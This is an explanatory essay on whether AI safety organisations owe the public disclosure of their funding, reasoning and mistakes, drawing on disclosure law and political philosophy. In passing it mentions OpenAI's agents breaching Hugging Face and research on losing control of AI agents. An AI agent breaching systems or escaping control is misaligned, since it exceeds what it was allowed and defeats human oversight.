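# Should AI safety organisations be more open with the public? The arguments for publishing their reasoning and conduct

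## Who are the AI safety organisations, and what must they disclose?

AI safety organisations are nonprofits, companies, funders and campaigns whose main stated aim is to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The term excludes the firms that build it. These organisations do research, test models, bring newcomers into the field, lobby governments and, more recently, spend money on elections. Much of what they ask of AI companies (the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) is disclosure, including safety plans, test results and accident reports. Whether the organisations owe the public similar disclosure about themselves is a separate question, and the law settles only a small part of it.

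In 2025 the California legislature considered SB 53, which requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors, meaning outside groups that promoted it alongside the senator who carried it. Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode Justice, which now calls itself Encode, said in a statement from the group that the bill "reflects a common-sense consensus on AI development". A Californian who read that might want to know who funds Encode and how it concluded that this bill was the right one.

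Encode's *Donate* page names seven institutional funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but not the amount each gave. The Future of Life Institute's grant record *Encode* (2025) supplies one of the missing figures, $250,000 for general support. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at the leading AI companies, but accepts gifts from those companies' ordinary employees.

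In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Jason Kwon of OpenAI said the company was curious whether Encode was working with third parties that had a commercial interest against OpenAI. The competitor in question was Elon Musk, with whom OpenAI was in litigation. Calvin answered, in a thread that thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, that Musk does not fund Encode and has never spoken to it, and that the subpoena also demanded all his private communications about SB 53. Any reader might ask about Encode's funders, but demanding a campaigner's private messages about a bill goes much further, and someone could think the question reasonable and the demand an abuse.

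### The kinds of organisation

Advocacy groups, such as Encode, work to get laws passed. Research nonprofits study the technology and its dangers. One of them, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Third-party evaluators test AI companies' models or review the companies' safety claims. One evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and publishes research on whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents.

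Redwood's grant came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy and the funder that appears most often in this field. It is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication that covers AI for decision-makers. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which also supports fellows, and many people enter the field through fellowship programmes like this. Whether a news outlet counts as a safety organisation is debatable. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) promises a range of opinions and independence from funders, but it also states as a core view that AI could pose "significant societal-scale risks", and its reporters work from that view. Readers of Redwood's findings and Transformer's coverage should know that the same foundation funds both.

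The newest kind of organisation spends money on elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, has raised $11.7 million. The group divides the money between a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, and a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may lobby without limit. Curi puts total spending by safety groups and individual donors in the 2026 election cycle at $48 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leading figures have given over $180 million to political groups in the same cycle. This larger figure includes money from Anthropic, which backs a group that supports safety-minded candidates, so the two totals do not show the relative strength of two opposing sides.

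### Working inside institutions and campaigning outside them

For most of the field's history, its members preferred to argue for caution from jobs inside AI companies, government and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with results including the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the recruitment of strong technical staff to the UK's AI Security Institute. But the results were fragile, and the Trump administration rescinded the order.

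PauseAI, by contrast, holds protests and tries to use broad public support for halting the development of human-level AI to put pressure on politicians. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to trust industry or let it set the terms of debate. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, thinks a mass movement would "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals and would link sober organisations to protesters whom the public regards as cranks. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, replies that experts underrate the public's ability to follow a complicated subject. Most of the money has gone to insider groups. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls the grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the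 field, though Gates founded one of them and is asking for donations.

Public protest and insider influence raise different worries about openness. PauseAI's demand is public, as a protest's aim has to be, but outsiders cannot see who pays for the campaign or how well its leaders have checked their claims. Even the aims of insiders may be hard to see. They work through meetings, draft clauses and staff appointments, and can be effective without leaving anything for the public to read.

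### What an organisation can be open about

AI safety organisations vary a lot in what they disclose about money and personal ties. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that measures trends in AI, has a *Funders* page that lists every gift of $70,000 or more by donor, month and amount, including a grant of $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR names its supporters but doesn't give figures. It takes no money from AI companies and, unlike Encode, refuses donations from the staff of the leading ones. It also discloses that those companies give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, which few outsiders would have thought to ask about. Transformer forbids its staff to own shares in companies they cover and doesn't let a reporter whose spouse works at an AI company cover that company. It says that it does not disclose friendships.

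An organisation can also be open about its reasoning by publishing the grounds for its conclusions, how sure it is of them, and what would change its mind. This is usually called reasoning transparency. Revanur's phrase "common-sense consensus" contains none of these details. A press statement is a poor place to look for them, but a reader who wants to know why Encode chose SB 53 over another bill needs to be able to find them somewhere.

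Dealings with officials are harder to see from outside. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 records that the bill's authors dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns. An open sponsor would say which of those changes it had fought, which it had agreed to, and what it had asked for in private that never reached the text.

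The last category is mistakes, which organisations have the least incentive to disclose. Transformer promises to mark every correction except typo fixes and to repeat serious ones in its next newsletter. METR does something similar on a small scale. Its page lists things that AI systems will probably be able to do at some point, and a footnote says that earlier versions included finding new security flaws, which AI can now do. Both cases involve correcting published facts. Admitting that a campaign backed the wrong bill, or that a grant went to the wrong people, would do an organisation more harm, and no corrections policy covers such admissions.

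### Transparency, accountability and candour

Transparency, which people often confuse with accountability, means making information about an organisation available to outsiders. Accountability is a relationship in which one person can demand an explanation from another, judge it, and impose a penalty if it is poor.

A super PAC is very transparent but hardly accountable to the public. Under *Reports by Political Committees and Other Persons* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, it must identify each person who gives more than $200 in a year, with dates and amounts, and must itemise its spending. Anyone can read these reports, but a voter who dislikes what they find has no seat on the committee, no right to an answer and no donation to withdraw. Publicity has more effect when readers have some leverage. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, pulled a $25 million donation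 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that set out to discourage AI regulation, after OpenAI's staff, whom he needed, objected. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, say that reporting by their own outlet, Transformer, reportedly helped to provoke the staff.

Candour, by contrast, means saying what one believes and wants, including what the listener would want to know but has not asked. The same election rule lets a committee describe the purpose of a payment in one word, such as "media", "polling" or "salary". A committee can therefore report a million-dollar payment as "media" and comply in full without telling the public what it hopes to achieve.

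### The legal minimum in the United States

What an American organisation must reveal depends mainly on its legal form. Three forms matter here.

| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Who learns large donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited | No campaigning at all | The tax authority, but not the public |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed if not the primary activity | Normally neither |
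| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited spending, no gifts to candidates | Everyone |

The tax code sets the limits on lobbying and campaigning by nonprofits. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024) summarises these rules for Congress. A charity reports its income, spending, leaders' pay and lobbying expenditure to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year on Form 990. It must let anyone inspect the return, including its schedules, for three years, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*.

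The main exception is donors' names, which go on Schedule B of the return. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) generally require a charity to list everyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year. A charity that draws at least a third of its support from the public lists only those who gave more than the greater of $5,000 or 2 per cent of total contributions. In the IRS's example, a charity that received $700,000 lists only donors of more than $14,000, so even the IRS does not learn the name of someone who gave $11,000. Charities may remove all names and addresses from the public copy, but the amounts stay unless they would identify the donor. A reader can therefore learn that one person supplied half of a charity's budget, but not who it was. Private foundations, however, must let the public inspect their list of contributors, including the names.

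A 501(c)(4) organisation can do more political work than a 501(c)(3) charity and has to disclose less. The IRS confirms that lobbying can be its sole activity, and it may support or oppose candidates as long as that is not its primary activity. The exact limit is unclear because the IRS has never officially defined "primary activity", as Aprill (2019) points out in *Examining the Landscape of 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*. Since a 2020 regulation change, these groups no longer have to give donors' names even to the IRS. They write "N/A" on the form and keep the names in their own records in case the IRS asks. Critics call election spending by these groups "dark money" because the donors are not disclosed.

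A 501(c)(4), like any other group, must report its election spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) if it spends more than $250 on an election in a year, independently of the candidates. FindLaw's *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Again Upholds Transparency in Political Advertising Donations* describes an FEC rule under which groups did not have to name donors of more than $200 who had given to the organisation in general rather than for the advertisements. The FEC's *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees* notes that a court decision, *CREW v. FEC*, has since changed the requirements. Groups still do not have to name donors who give for their general work with no election in mind.

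Super PACs face the strictest rules on disclosing donors, perhaps because there are so few limits on the money they can take. They may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, and the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists only a few prohibited sources, such as foreign nationals and federal contractors. If the donor is a 501(c)(4), though, the public record shows only that group's name, not who funded it. Guardrails Alliance has both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). Anyone can look up who gave more than $200 to the super PAC, but donors to the 501(c)(4) can remain private, and the combined total of $11.7 million does not show how the money is divided between the two.

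The timing of disclosure also matters. Hashim and Irwin noticed that Building the Future, a sister committee of Leading the Future, reported receiving no donations up to 30 September 2026 and then spent $400,000 on a race in South Carolina. The money must have come in after that date.

Lobbying has its own federal law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), define a lobbyist as someone who is paid to lobby for a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. An organisation that employs such a person must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 of income from the client. Registered organisations report every quarter which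 issues and bills they worked on, which lobbyists did the work, which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and what it cost to the nearest $10,000.

That leaves out most of what a curious citizen would ask. The organisation must name the chamber it lobbied but not the member of Congress, and it need not record what it requested or argued. A foundation that pays for the lobbying appears only if it also takes an active part in planning or directing the work. Under the Act's own accounting method, the cost of placing advertisements that urge citizens to write to their representatives does not count as a lobbying expense, so public campaigning can be almost invisible in these filings. The Act also covers only contacts with federal officials. Encode's work on SB 53 took place in Sacramento, where California's separate lobbying rules apply.

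### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law resembles American law on donors but requires less disclosure of lobbying. Charities in England and Wales above a modest size file accounts and an annual report, which the Charity Commission publishes, but they need not name ordinary donors. The Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014 set up a register of consultant lobbyists, meaning people who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of a paying client. A charity whose own staff do its lobbying need not register. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, so some of this contact is still made public. Groups that campaign at elections without standing candidates must register with the Electoral Commission once their spending passes set limits, and must report larger donations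 towards that campaigning.

The European Union has no charity law of its own, and a nonprofit's accounts follow the rules of the country where it is based. The EU does have a Transparency Register, based on a 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Registration is a condition of many meetings with senior officials. A registered nonprofit that represents no commercial interest must state its budget and main sources of funding, and must name any contributor who supplies more than 10 per cent of that budget if the sum exceeds €10,000. This rule is stricter than the one in the United States, where a group funded mostly by one foundation could leave the foundation's name out of the public copy of its tax return.

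## Does influence over AI policy create a duty to explain oneself?

No law obliges Encode to tell Californians why it sponsored SB 53 rather than some other bill. The argument that it ought to tell them anyway runs as follows, and it covers Encode's allies too:

1. AI safety organisations try to shape rules that bind everyone.
2. The people who live under those rules did not choose the organisations and cannot remove them.
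3. Whoever exercises influence of this kind owes an account to the people it affects.
4. So AI safety organisations owe those people an account.

An account here means an explanation of what an organisation wants, why it wants it and who pays for the work. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005) hold that full accountability also requires agreed standards for judging the explanation and a way to penalise a poor one. Californians have not agreed such standards with Encode and cannot penalise it, so the argument supports at most a duty to explain.

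### Influence that nobody voted for

The argument has a gap, because premise 1 is about trying to shape rules, premise 3 is about actually shaping them, and many campaigns fail. Some do succeed. SB 53 is now law, though nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the text came from its sponsors. "Bind everyone" is also too strong, because SB 53 binds only a handful of very large companies. It affects everyone else indirectly, through the accidents it prevents or fails to prevent and through any delay to useful products. Some safety organisations also have very little influence on the rules. If a legislator quotes one of Epoch AI's charts, Epoch's influence on the law is real but very small. Premise 1 is therefore true only of some organisations, and the rules they influence affect nearly everyone.

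Premise 2 is easier to defend. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in Boston Review that it is odd, in a democracy, for charitable foundations to have public influence with so little accountability. Voters can remove a politician and customers can leave a company, but a foundation has neither voters nor customers. Reich quotes the judge Richard Posner, who called the perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". The Gates Foundation gave away $3.4 billion in 2011, and a parent who disliked its plans for American schools could not vote the Gateses out. Foundations must spend at least five per cent of their assets each year and file a tax form, but they need not publish a strategy or evaluate their grants.

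Reich adds that the public helps to pay for philanthropy. By one estimate, tax breaks for charitable giving cost the US Treasury $53.7 billion in 2011. He retells a story in which the financier George Soros reportedly ended an argument at his own foundation by saying that the money was his, and a junior employee pointed out that about half of it would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. If taxpayers fund part of the work, they have some claim to hear what it is for. But this reasoning fits AI policy badly, because donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but not gifts to a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC. The tax argument therefore applies mainly to charities, which may lobby only a little, and hardly at all to the groups that do the most political work.

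Being unelected does not disqualify anyone from speaking for others. Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* examines a question that The Economist asked, evidently rhetorically, in 2000. She uses the term "self-appointed representatives" for people and groups that claim to speak for others without election or public office, such as Martin Luther King, who spoke for many Black Americans who had never chosen him. She thinks such representatives can benefit democracy, particularly when they speak for people whom elections serve badly. But she distinguishes the people an organisation claims to represent from those who can authorise it and hold it to account. The musician Bono claims to speak for Africans who suffer from poverty and disease, but he seeks authorisation from the seven million members of his organisation, ONE. If few of those members are the Africans he speaks for, the arrangement may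 be paternalistic even when it does good.

Many AI safety organisations speak for one group of people but answer to another. When Sneha Revanur of Encode called SB 53 a "common-sense consensus", she was claiming to voice what most people think, but the people who can withdraw Encode's support are its donors. Groups that speak for future generations have a harder problem, since people who do not exist yet cannot authorise anyone. Montanaro notes in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* that, under most standard theories, such work would be undemocratic whatever good it achieved. Her own, milder view is that people may benefit from a representative they cannot control, but that everyone else should then look especially carefully at the results. They can hardly do that if the organisation explains nothing.

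On Montanaro's account, an organisation becomes a representative if it claims to be one and the relevant decision-makers accept that claim. A nonprofit that claims to speak for worried parents therefore represents them before a committee that accepts the claim, even if most of the parents have never heard of it. Her reasoning does not apply to groups that claim only expertise. METR, for instance, does not claim to speak for anyone, so if it owes the public an explanation, the duty must have some other basis.

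### Whom the organisations should answer to

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the weakest phrase in that premise is "the people it affects". Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who may hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model it is those who granted the power, and in the participation model it is those affected by its use. They use this distinction to explain why the World Bank and its critics argue from different ideas of accountability. Bank officials answer to the governments that set the Bank up and think the activists answer to nobody, while the activists think the Bank should answer to the poor people its loans affect.

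Under the delegation model, Encode already does what it should. Its funders gave it money, it presumably reports to them, and they can stop paying. Grant and Keohane accept that this is delegation only "in this very limited sense", because activists mostly start such organisations themselves and no public body gives them a mandate. The accountability argument depends on the participation model, which has a well-known defect. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected by a decision gave people a right to take part in it, everyone who buys petrol could attend meetings of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. Similarly, SB 53 affects a student in Jakarta who uses ChatGPT, but it would be strange for her to have a say in a Californian nonprofit's lobbying.

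The problem is smaller here for two reasons. Within a democracy, the law defines a public, so Californians and their legislators have the first claim on an explanation of a Californian bill. An explanation is also much easier to share than a vote. Adding a million voters dilutes everyone's say, but a page setting out Encode's reasons takes no more work to produce if the student in Jakarta reads it too. The problem returns for groups that campaign for international treaties, since no world public exists that could judge the explanation and act on it.

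### Kant's publicity test

None of this shows why influence should create a duty. Immanuel Kant offered one possible ground in "Perpetual Peace" (1795), an essay on how states might end war for good. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, cannot survive publicity. A plan fails this test if announcing its maxim would give everyone reason to resist and so defeat the plan. One of Kant's examples is a state that makes promises to its allies but reserves the right to break them when its survival is at stake. If it announced this policy, nobody would ally with it.

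Suppose an organisation plans to ask California's legislators to restore the independent audits that were dropped from SB 53, because it thinks companies should not audit themselves. It could announce this plan without undermining it. The companies' lobbyists would come to the hearing anyway, and a legislator who likes audits would have no less reason to vote for them.

Now suppose a funder sets up six groups with different names and pays each to send the committee its own letter in favour of audits, so that members will think six independent organisations agree. No legislator who knew this would give the letters the weight the funder wanted. The plan works only while it stays secret, so it fails the test. Both plans target the same clause in the same bill, but they differ in whether legislators can know how the organisation is trying to persuade them.

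The test has awkward cases. If a group wants audits from 2030 but would settle for 2032, admitting this before the negotiation would leave it with 2032, yet few people would call its silence unjust. Stating the maxim more generally can rescue the test, since anyone can announce the principle "keep your final offer to yourself while bargaining". But the result then depends heavily on who chooses the wording, and an organisation that judges its own plans will tend to choose wording that favours them.

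The test also favours the strong over the weak. Kant concluded from it that a people may never rebel, even against a tyrant who has violated their rights, because they could not announce their intention in advance. The ruler, who has the army, can openly announce that he will execute rebels. Kant recognised that passing the test does not prove a plan just, since someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. He seems less troubled that a just plan might fail the test. A small nonprofit, for example, may hide its plans from a company rich enough to subpoena it out of fear rather than because the plans are unjust.

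Kant's test is hypothetical, though, which is its main shortcoming for the accountability argument. A plan passes if its principle *could* be public, even if nobody publishes it. Kant also proposed, but did not develop, a second principle that maxims which *need* publicity to succeed agree with both justice and politics. PauseAI's protests do well by this standard, because a campaign to win over the public cannot succeed in secret. Groups that work through private meetings cannot claim the same support from it.

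### Bentham and Rawls on officials

Jeremy Bentham argued for publication in *On Publicity*, calling secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" that had no place as the normal practice of a settled government. He reasoned that legislators have a motive to do their job when they know the public is watching, and that seeing what legislators did gives voters something to judge them by. In *The Principles of International Law*, he also put the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy, who must at least describe a case where openness would do some specific harm. If that rule applied to Encode, it would have to show what harm would come from telling a curious Californian what it asked for in Sacramento, and she would not have to show why she needs to know.

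But Bentham was writing about governments, and he sometimes favoured secrecy for private people. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth* describes his design for the Sotimion, a residence where unmarried pregnant women could live hidden from a public that would have harmed them. His reasons for publicity apply to an advocacy group when it does some of a parliament's work, for example by writing clauses that legislators adopt. They apply much less to the private lives of its staff and members.

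In *Political Liberalism* (1993) and "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), the American political philosopher John Rawls argued that those who exercise political power over free and equal citizens should justify it with reasons those citizens could reasonably accept, which rules out relying on a single religion or philosophy. In the later essay, this standard, which he called public reason, applies to judges, legislators, heads of government and candidates for office. Ordinary citizens meet it by judging officials as if they were legislators themselves. Churches, universities and other associations belong to what Rawls called the background culture, where people may argue from whatever premises they like. The distinction rests on the state's power to compel obedience, since a company has to obey a statute it dislikes, while a church member who dislikes its teaching can leave.

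On this view an AI safety organisation is an association, and most of what it publishes is background culture. The distinction is less clear when a senator adopts a clause the organisation drafted and has to defend it in public. Suppose the drafters wanted the clause because they believe people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now. Many voters would reject that belief, so the senator would have to appeal to something more widely shared, such as the danger of a serious accident within the next few years. Rawls thought officials should sincerely believe that the reasons they give are sufficient, and the senator can hardly judge whether they are without knowing what the clause was for. Even so, Rawls provides only modest support for the accountability argument. He was mainly concerned with constitutional questions and basic justice, reporting rules for AI companies may involve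 neither, and public reason does not require anyone to name a donor.

### The case against a general duty

The most natural objection to such a duty is that lobbying is ordinary citizenship. A woman who writes to her senator about AI owes nobody a further explanation, and on this view neither do a few thousand people who pool their money in a nonprofit and hire someone to make their case. Free speech and free association exist to protect such people, especially when their cause is unpopular, and a duty to explain could give their opponents a list of things to attack. Hall (2013), in *Philanthropy, the Nonprofit Sector & the Democratic Dilemma*, describes the underlying conflict as one between voice and equality. Everyone has a right to speak through such groups, but those with money speak much louder and have sometimes overwhelmed the popular will. The objection is strong for the letter-writer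 and weakens as the money grows. It is also strongest against legal compulsion, since people can have every right to stay silent and still ought to explain themselves.

Defenders of advocacy also point out that Encode can ask for whatever it likes, but elected legislators decide, and voters can remove them. SB 53 supports this point, since its authors weakened it to satisfy opponents. On this view, a duty on Encode would be redundant because the people with the power already have to answer for it. But voters can judge a legislator's decision much better if they know who asked for it and what reasons they gave. Legislators themselves often depend on outside groups for technical advice about AI, and they can discount a biased adviser only if they know about the bias. So the main responsibility lies with the legislator, but the organisation still has a duty to give legislators, and eventually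 voters, enough information to judge for themselves.

Safety organisations also have no coercive power. Montanaro says that self-appointed representatives work mainly through publicity, advocacy and persuasion. Persuasion based on false claims can still do damage. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from disposing of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the North Sea, alleging that it held 5,000 tons of oil, vastly more than Shell's estimate. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that its figure was much too high. An independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's estimate. Grant and Keohane use this case to show that a group whose only power is information can abuse that power. They also think that most such groups are too weak to do serious harm, because they depend on their reputations and their donors. A group becomes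 dangerous when it is so credible that it can make false claims without being harmed by them.

The last objection is that the argument applies to too many organisations. Food banks lobby for benefits and hospitals lobby for funding, and nobody elected them either. If influence creates a duty, every charity in the country must publish its reasoning, which would burden small ones with pointless paperwork. There is also little reason to single out nonprofits. Grant and Keohane cite a 2003 study by the One World Trust that scored seven nonprofits, six companies and five intergovernmental bodies on the same eight criteria and found no significant difference between the three groups. The sample is tiny, but the result gives no support to the idea that nonprofits are unusually unaccountable. The best response is that the principle does cover food banks but requires little of them. A food bank that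 wants a council grant should say what the money is for, as food banks generally do.

### A duty that grows with influence

All four objections work well for a small group that only offers arguments, but they lose force as a group gains money, credibility and a role in official decisions. The duty to explain should therefore grow with the organisation's influence on decisions, with the harm a mistake would do, especially if nobody could undo it, and with how closely the organisation's work resembles an official's. The last factor probably matters most. A legislator who hears an argument can weigh it, but a legislator who copies an organisation's draft clause into a bill, or a regulator who accepts a test result it cannot repeat, has handed over part of the job. The usual reply that someone else makes the decision is then no longer quite true.

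A duty that grows with influence is vague, and the organisation itself will usually decide how much influence it has. It has a strong incentive to understate its influence to journalists and overstate it to donors. Its fundraising letters provide a rough check, because an organisation that takes credit for a law there cannot also claim that its role was too minor to explain. The duty may also grow without anyone intending it, since a successful group can accumulate influence whatever its motives, a tendency that the researcher Richard Ngo calls structural power-seeking.

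A dozen volunteers with $30,000 a year who ask a state senator to vote for a reporting bill have little influence, because the senator can ignore them. They should say who they are, what they want and their main reason for wanting it, and should name any backer whose identity would change how the senator heard them. One page on a website would be enough. They don't owe anyone their emails or the names of people who gave $50, because small donors have a claim to associate in private. The number of staff is a poor guide to influence, though. Fortune described Encode as a three-person nonprofit, but three people who sponsor a law that governs OpenAI and Google have far more influence than the volunteers. Encode ought to publish its case for SB 53 over the alternatives and, once the bargaining is finished, what it asked legislators to change. That would still reveal far less than the private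 messages that OpenAI's subpoena demanded.

Coefficient Giving is a large funder that supports Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Transformer, among others. Even if it never spoke to a legislator, it would influence AI policy by deciding which researchers and journalists can afford to keep working. These are also the people best placed to criticise it. Reich writes in Boston Review that organisations seeking grants rarely criticise foundations, and that people who become foundation officers often find themselves flattered. Because Coefficient Giving cannot count on the usual criticism from its peers, it owes the public a list of its grants with amounts, and its reasons for the large ones. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin worries that foundations can compromise the independence of the groups they pay, and Reich agrees, so it should also disclose any seat on a grantee's board or say in a grantee's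 decisions.

Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, objected in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* that foundations already feel plenty of pressure. They worry about their reputations and hostile legislators, and critics often accuse them of being too cautious about sensitive subjects. He thought Reich's real complaint was about wealth, since a rich individual who spends money on policy has fewer disclosure duties than a foundation and no comparable limits on lobbying. Reich answered in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that reputation is the wrong kind of pressure. He defends foundations on the grounds that they are free to pay for things the majority does not want and to run long, risky experiments that would deter a company with quarterly results or a politician facing an election. A foundation worried about its reputation will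 avoid such experiments because they might fail.

Explanations invite criticism, which could discourage funders from making risky grants. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants funders to explain themselves. Funding research on AI risk when few politicians cared about it is a good example of the kind of bet Reich had in mind. A funder can reduce the problem by publishing its reasons when it makes a grant, including how likely it thinks the project is to fail. If it said openly that a project had a one-in-two chance of failing, the failure should embarrass it less than one it has to explain afterwards. Even so, some worthwhile grants would probably still go unmade.

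**An evaluator whose findings a regulator relies on.** Suppose a regulator lets a company release a new model because a nonprofit like METR has tested it and found the risk acceptable. The evaluator has no legal power, but its judgement has the effect of an official decision. If it is wrong, a dangerous model could reach millions of people, or a company could lose months over a danger that did not exist. The objections that protected the volunteers have almost no force here. The evaluator should publish its methods, what it lacked the time or access to test, who paid for the work, and any disagreement among its staff. Its report should also include details like METR's disclosure that AI companies give it free use of their models. The company should have a chance to reply before the regulator acts.

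This evaluator would also be accountable in the full sense. In Grant and Keohane's account, people give a trustee power and discretion over how to use it, then judge whether the trustee used it for its intended purpose. The regulator could judge the evaluator this way and drop it if its work was poor, which the public cannot do to Encode or Coefficient Giving. The regulator could also read the parts of a report that would be dangerous to publish, such as instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon. The public version could state that those parts exist and who has checked them.

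## Does asking AI companies for openness oblige the asker to practise it?

A small volunteer group with no influence on any law owes the public very little explanation, but it can still be hypocritical. If it demands that Google DeepMind publish its whistleblowing policy when the group has never written one, somebody at Google will point that out. This argument depends on what a group asks of others, and the group's size hardly matters. In *Who are the global terrorists?*, Noam Chomsky calls it a moral truism that anyone who proposes a principle for their opponents must insist that it applies to them too. However, a principle that covers a company building a dangerous machine may not cover a small nonprofit.

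### What the organisations ask for and what the law now requires

Safety groups ask AI companies for published plans for managing severe risks, reports on current risks, accident reports, policies that protect whistleblowers, and outside audits. Companies have made the most progress on the plans, usually called safety frameworks. A number of them agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the published frameworks, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

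Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* asks for much more. Redwood wants each company to collect all the significant evidence about its current risks in a report, including whether it kept its commitments, what went wrong, and what its employees say in interviews. Publicly named outside reviewers with no financial ties to the company would check the report and comment on anything the company had redacted.

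Three states have passed laws requiring much of this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect in January 2027, though the Illinois rules on frameworks and audits start in 2028.

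| Demand on AI companies | Where it is law | Nearest equivalent for a safety organisation | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | A published plan, with the evidence that would make the group change it | Partly |
| Risk report | All three, but only as summaries: public ones with each new model, and confidential ones to the state on risks from internal use, by default every three months | The evidence for and against a bill or grant, including harm it might do | Partly |
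| Incident reports | All three, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the others | A public list of mistakes | Loosely |
| Whistleblowing policy | California and Illinois require protection and an anonymous channel, but not publication | The group's own policy | Yes |
| Outside audit | Illinois only | Outside review of research or grants | For evaluators and large funders |

The parallel for frameworks is only partial because the penalties differ. California can seek up to $1 million from a large company that fails to follow its own framework, whereas a nonprofit that ignores its published plan risks at most its donors' disapproval.

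The incident rules require less public disclosure than they seem to. Companies report to a state agency, the reports are exempt from public-records law, and the public gets an anonymised summary once a year. A safety group that published a dated list of its own mistakes would be more open than these laws require OpenAI to be. But the laws cover incidents such as a company losing control of a model that then kills someone. A think tank's worst mistake in an average year is probably a bad chart or a wasted grant, which the public doesn't need to hear about within 72 hours.

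Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier AI companies, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, which had a late start date because the California State Assembly's privacy committee wanted to give an industry of AI auditors time to grow. In Illinois, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must report its own staff's conflicts of interest. An evaluator whose results a regulator relies on should accept a similar check, though a check by an accountant is enough for a small campaign group.

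Redwood prefers risk reports to safety cases, which are documents arguing that a model is safe, because it thinks writing a safety case puts researchers in the frame of mind of arguing for safety, under pressure to make the company look good. An advocacy group that writes only the case for its bill is under similar pressure. If Redwood is right, Encode's most useful publication on SB 53 would set out the best evidence that the bill would achieve little, alongside the reasons for backing it anyway. Few campaigners would give opposing lobbyists that document during a legislative session, but they could publish it after the vote.

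Some less well-known clauses have closer parallels. All three laws forbid a company to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. All three let companies redact trade secrets and dangerous details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. New York and Illinois also make privately held companies tell the state who owns 5 per cent or more of them. American charities already do roughly the same with their large donors, but 501(c)(4) groups do not.

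### The whistleblowing-policy campaign

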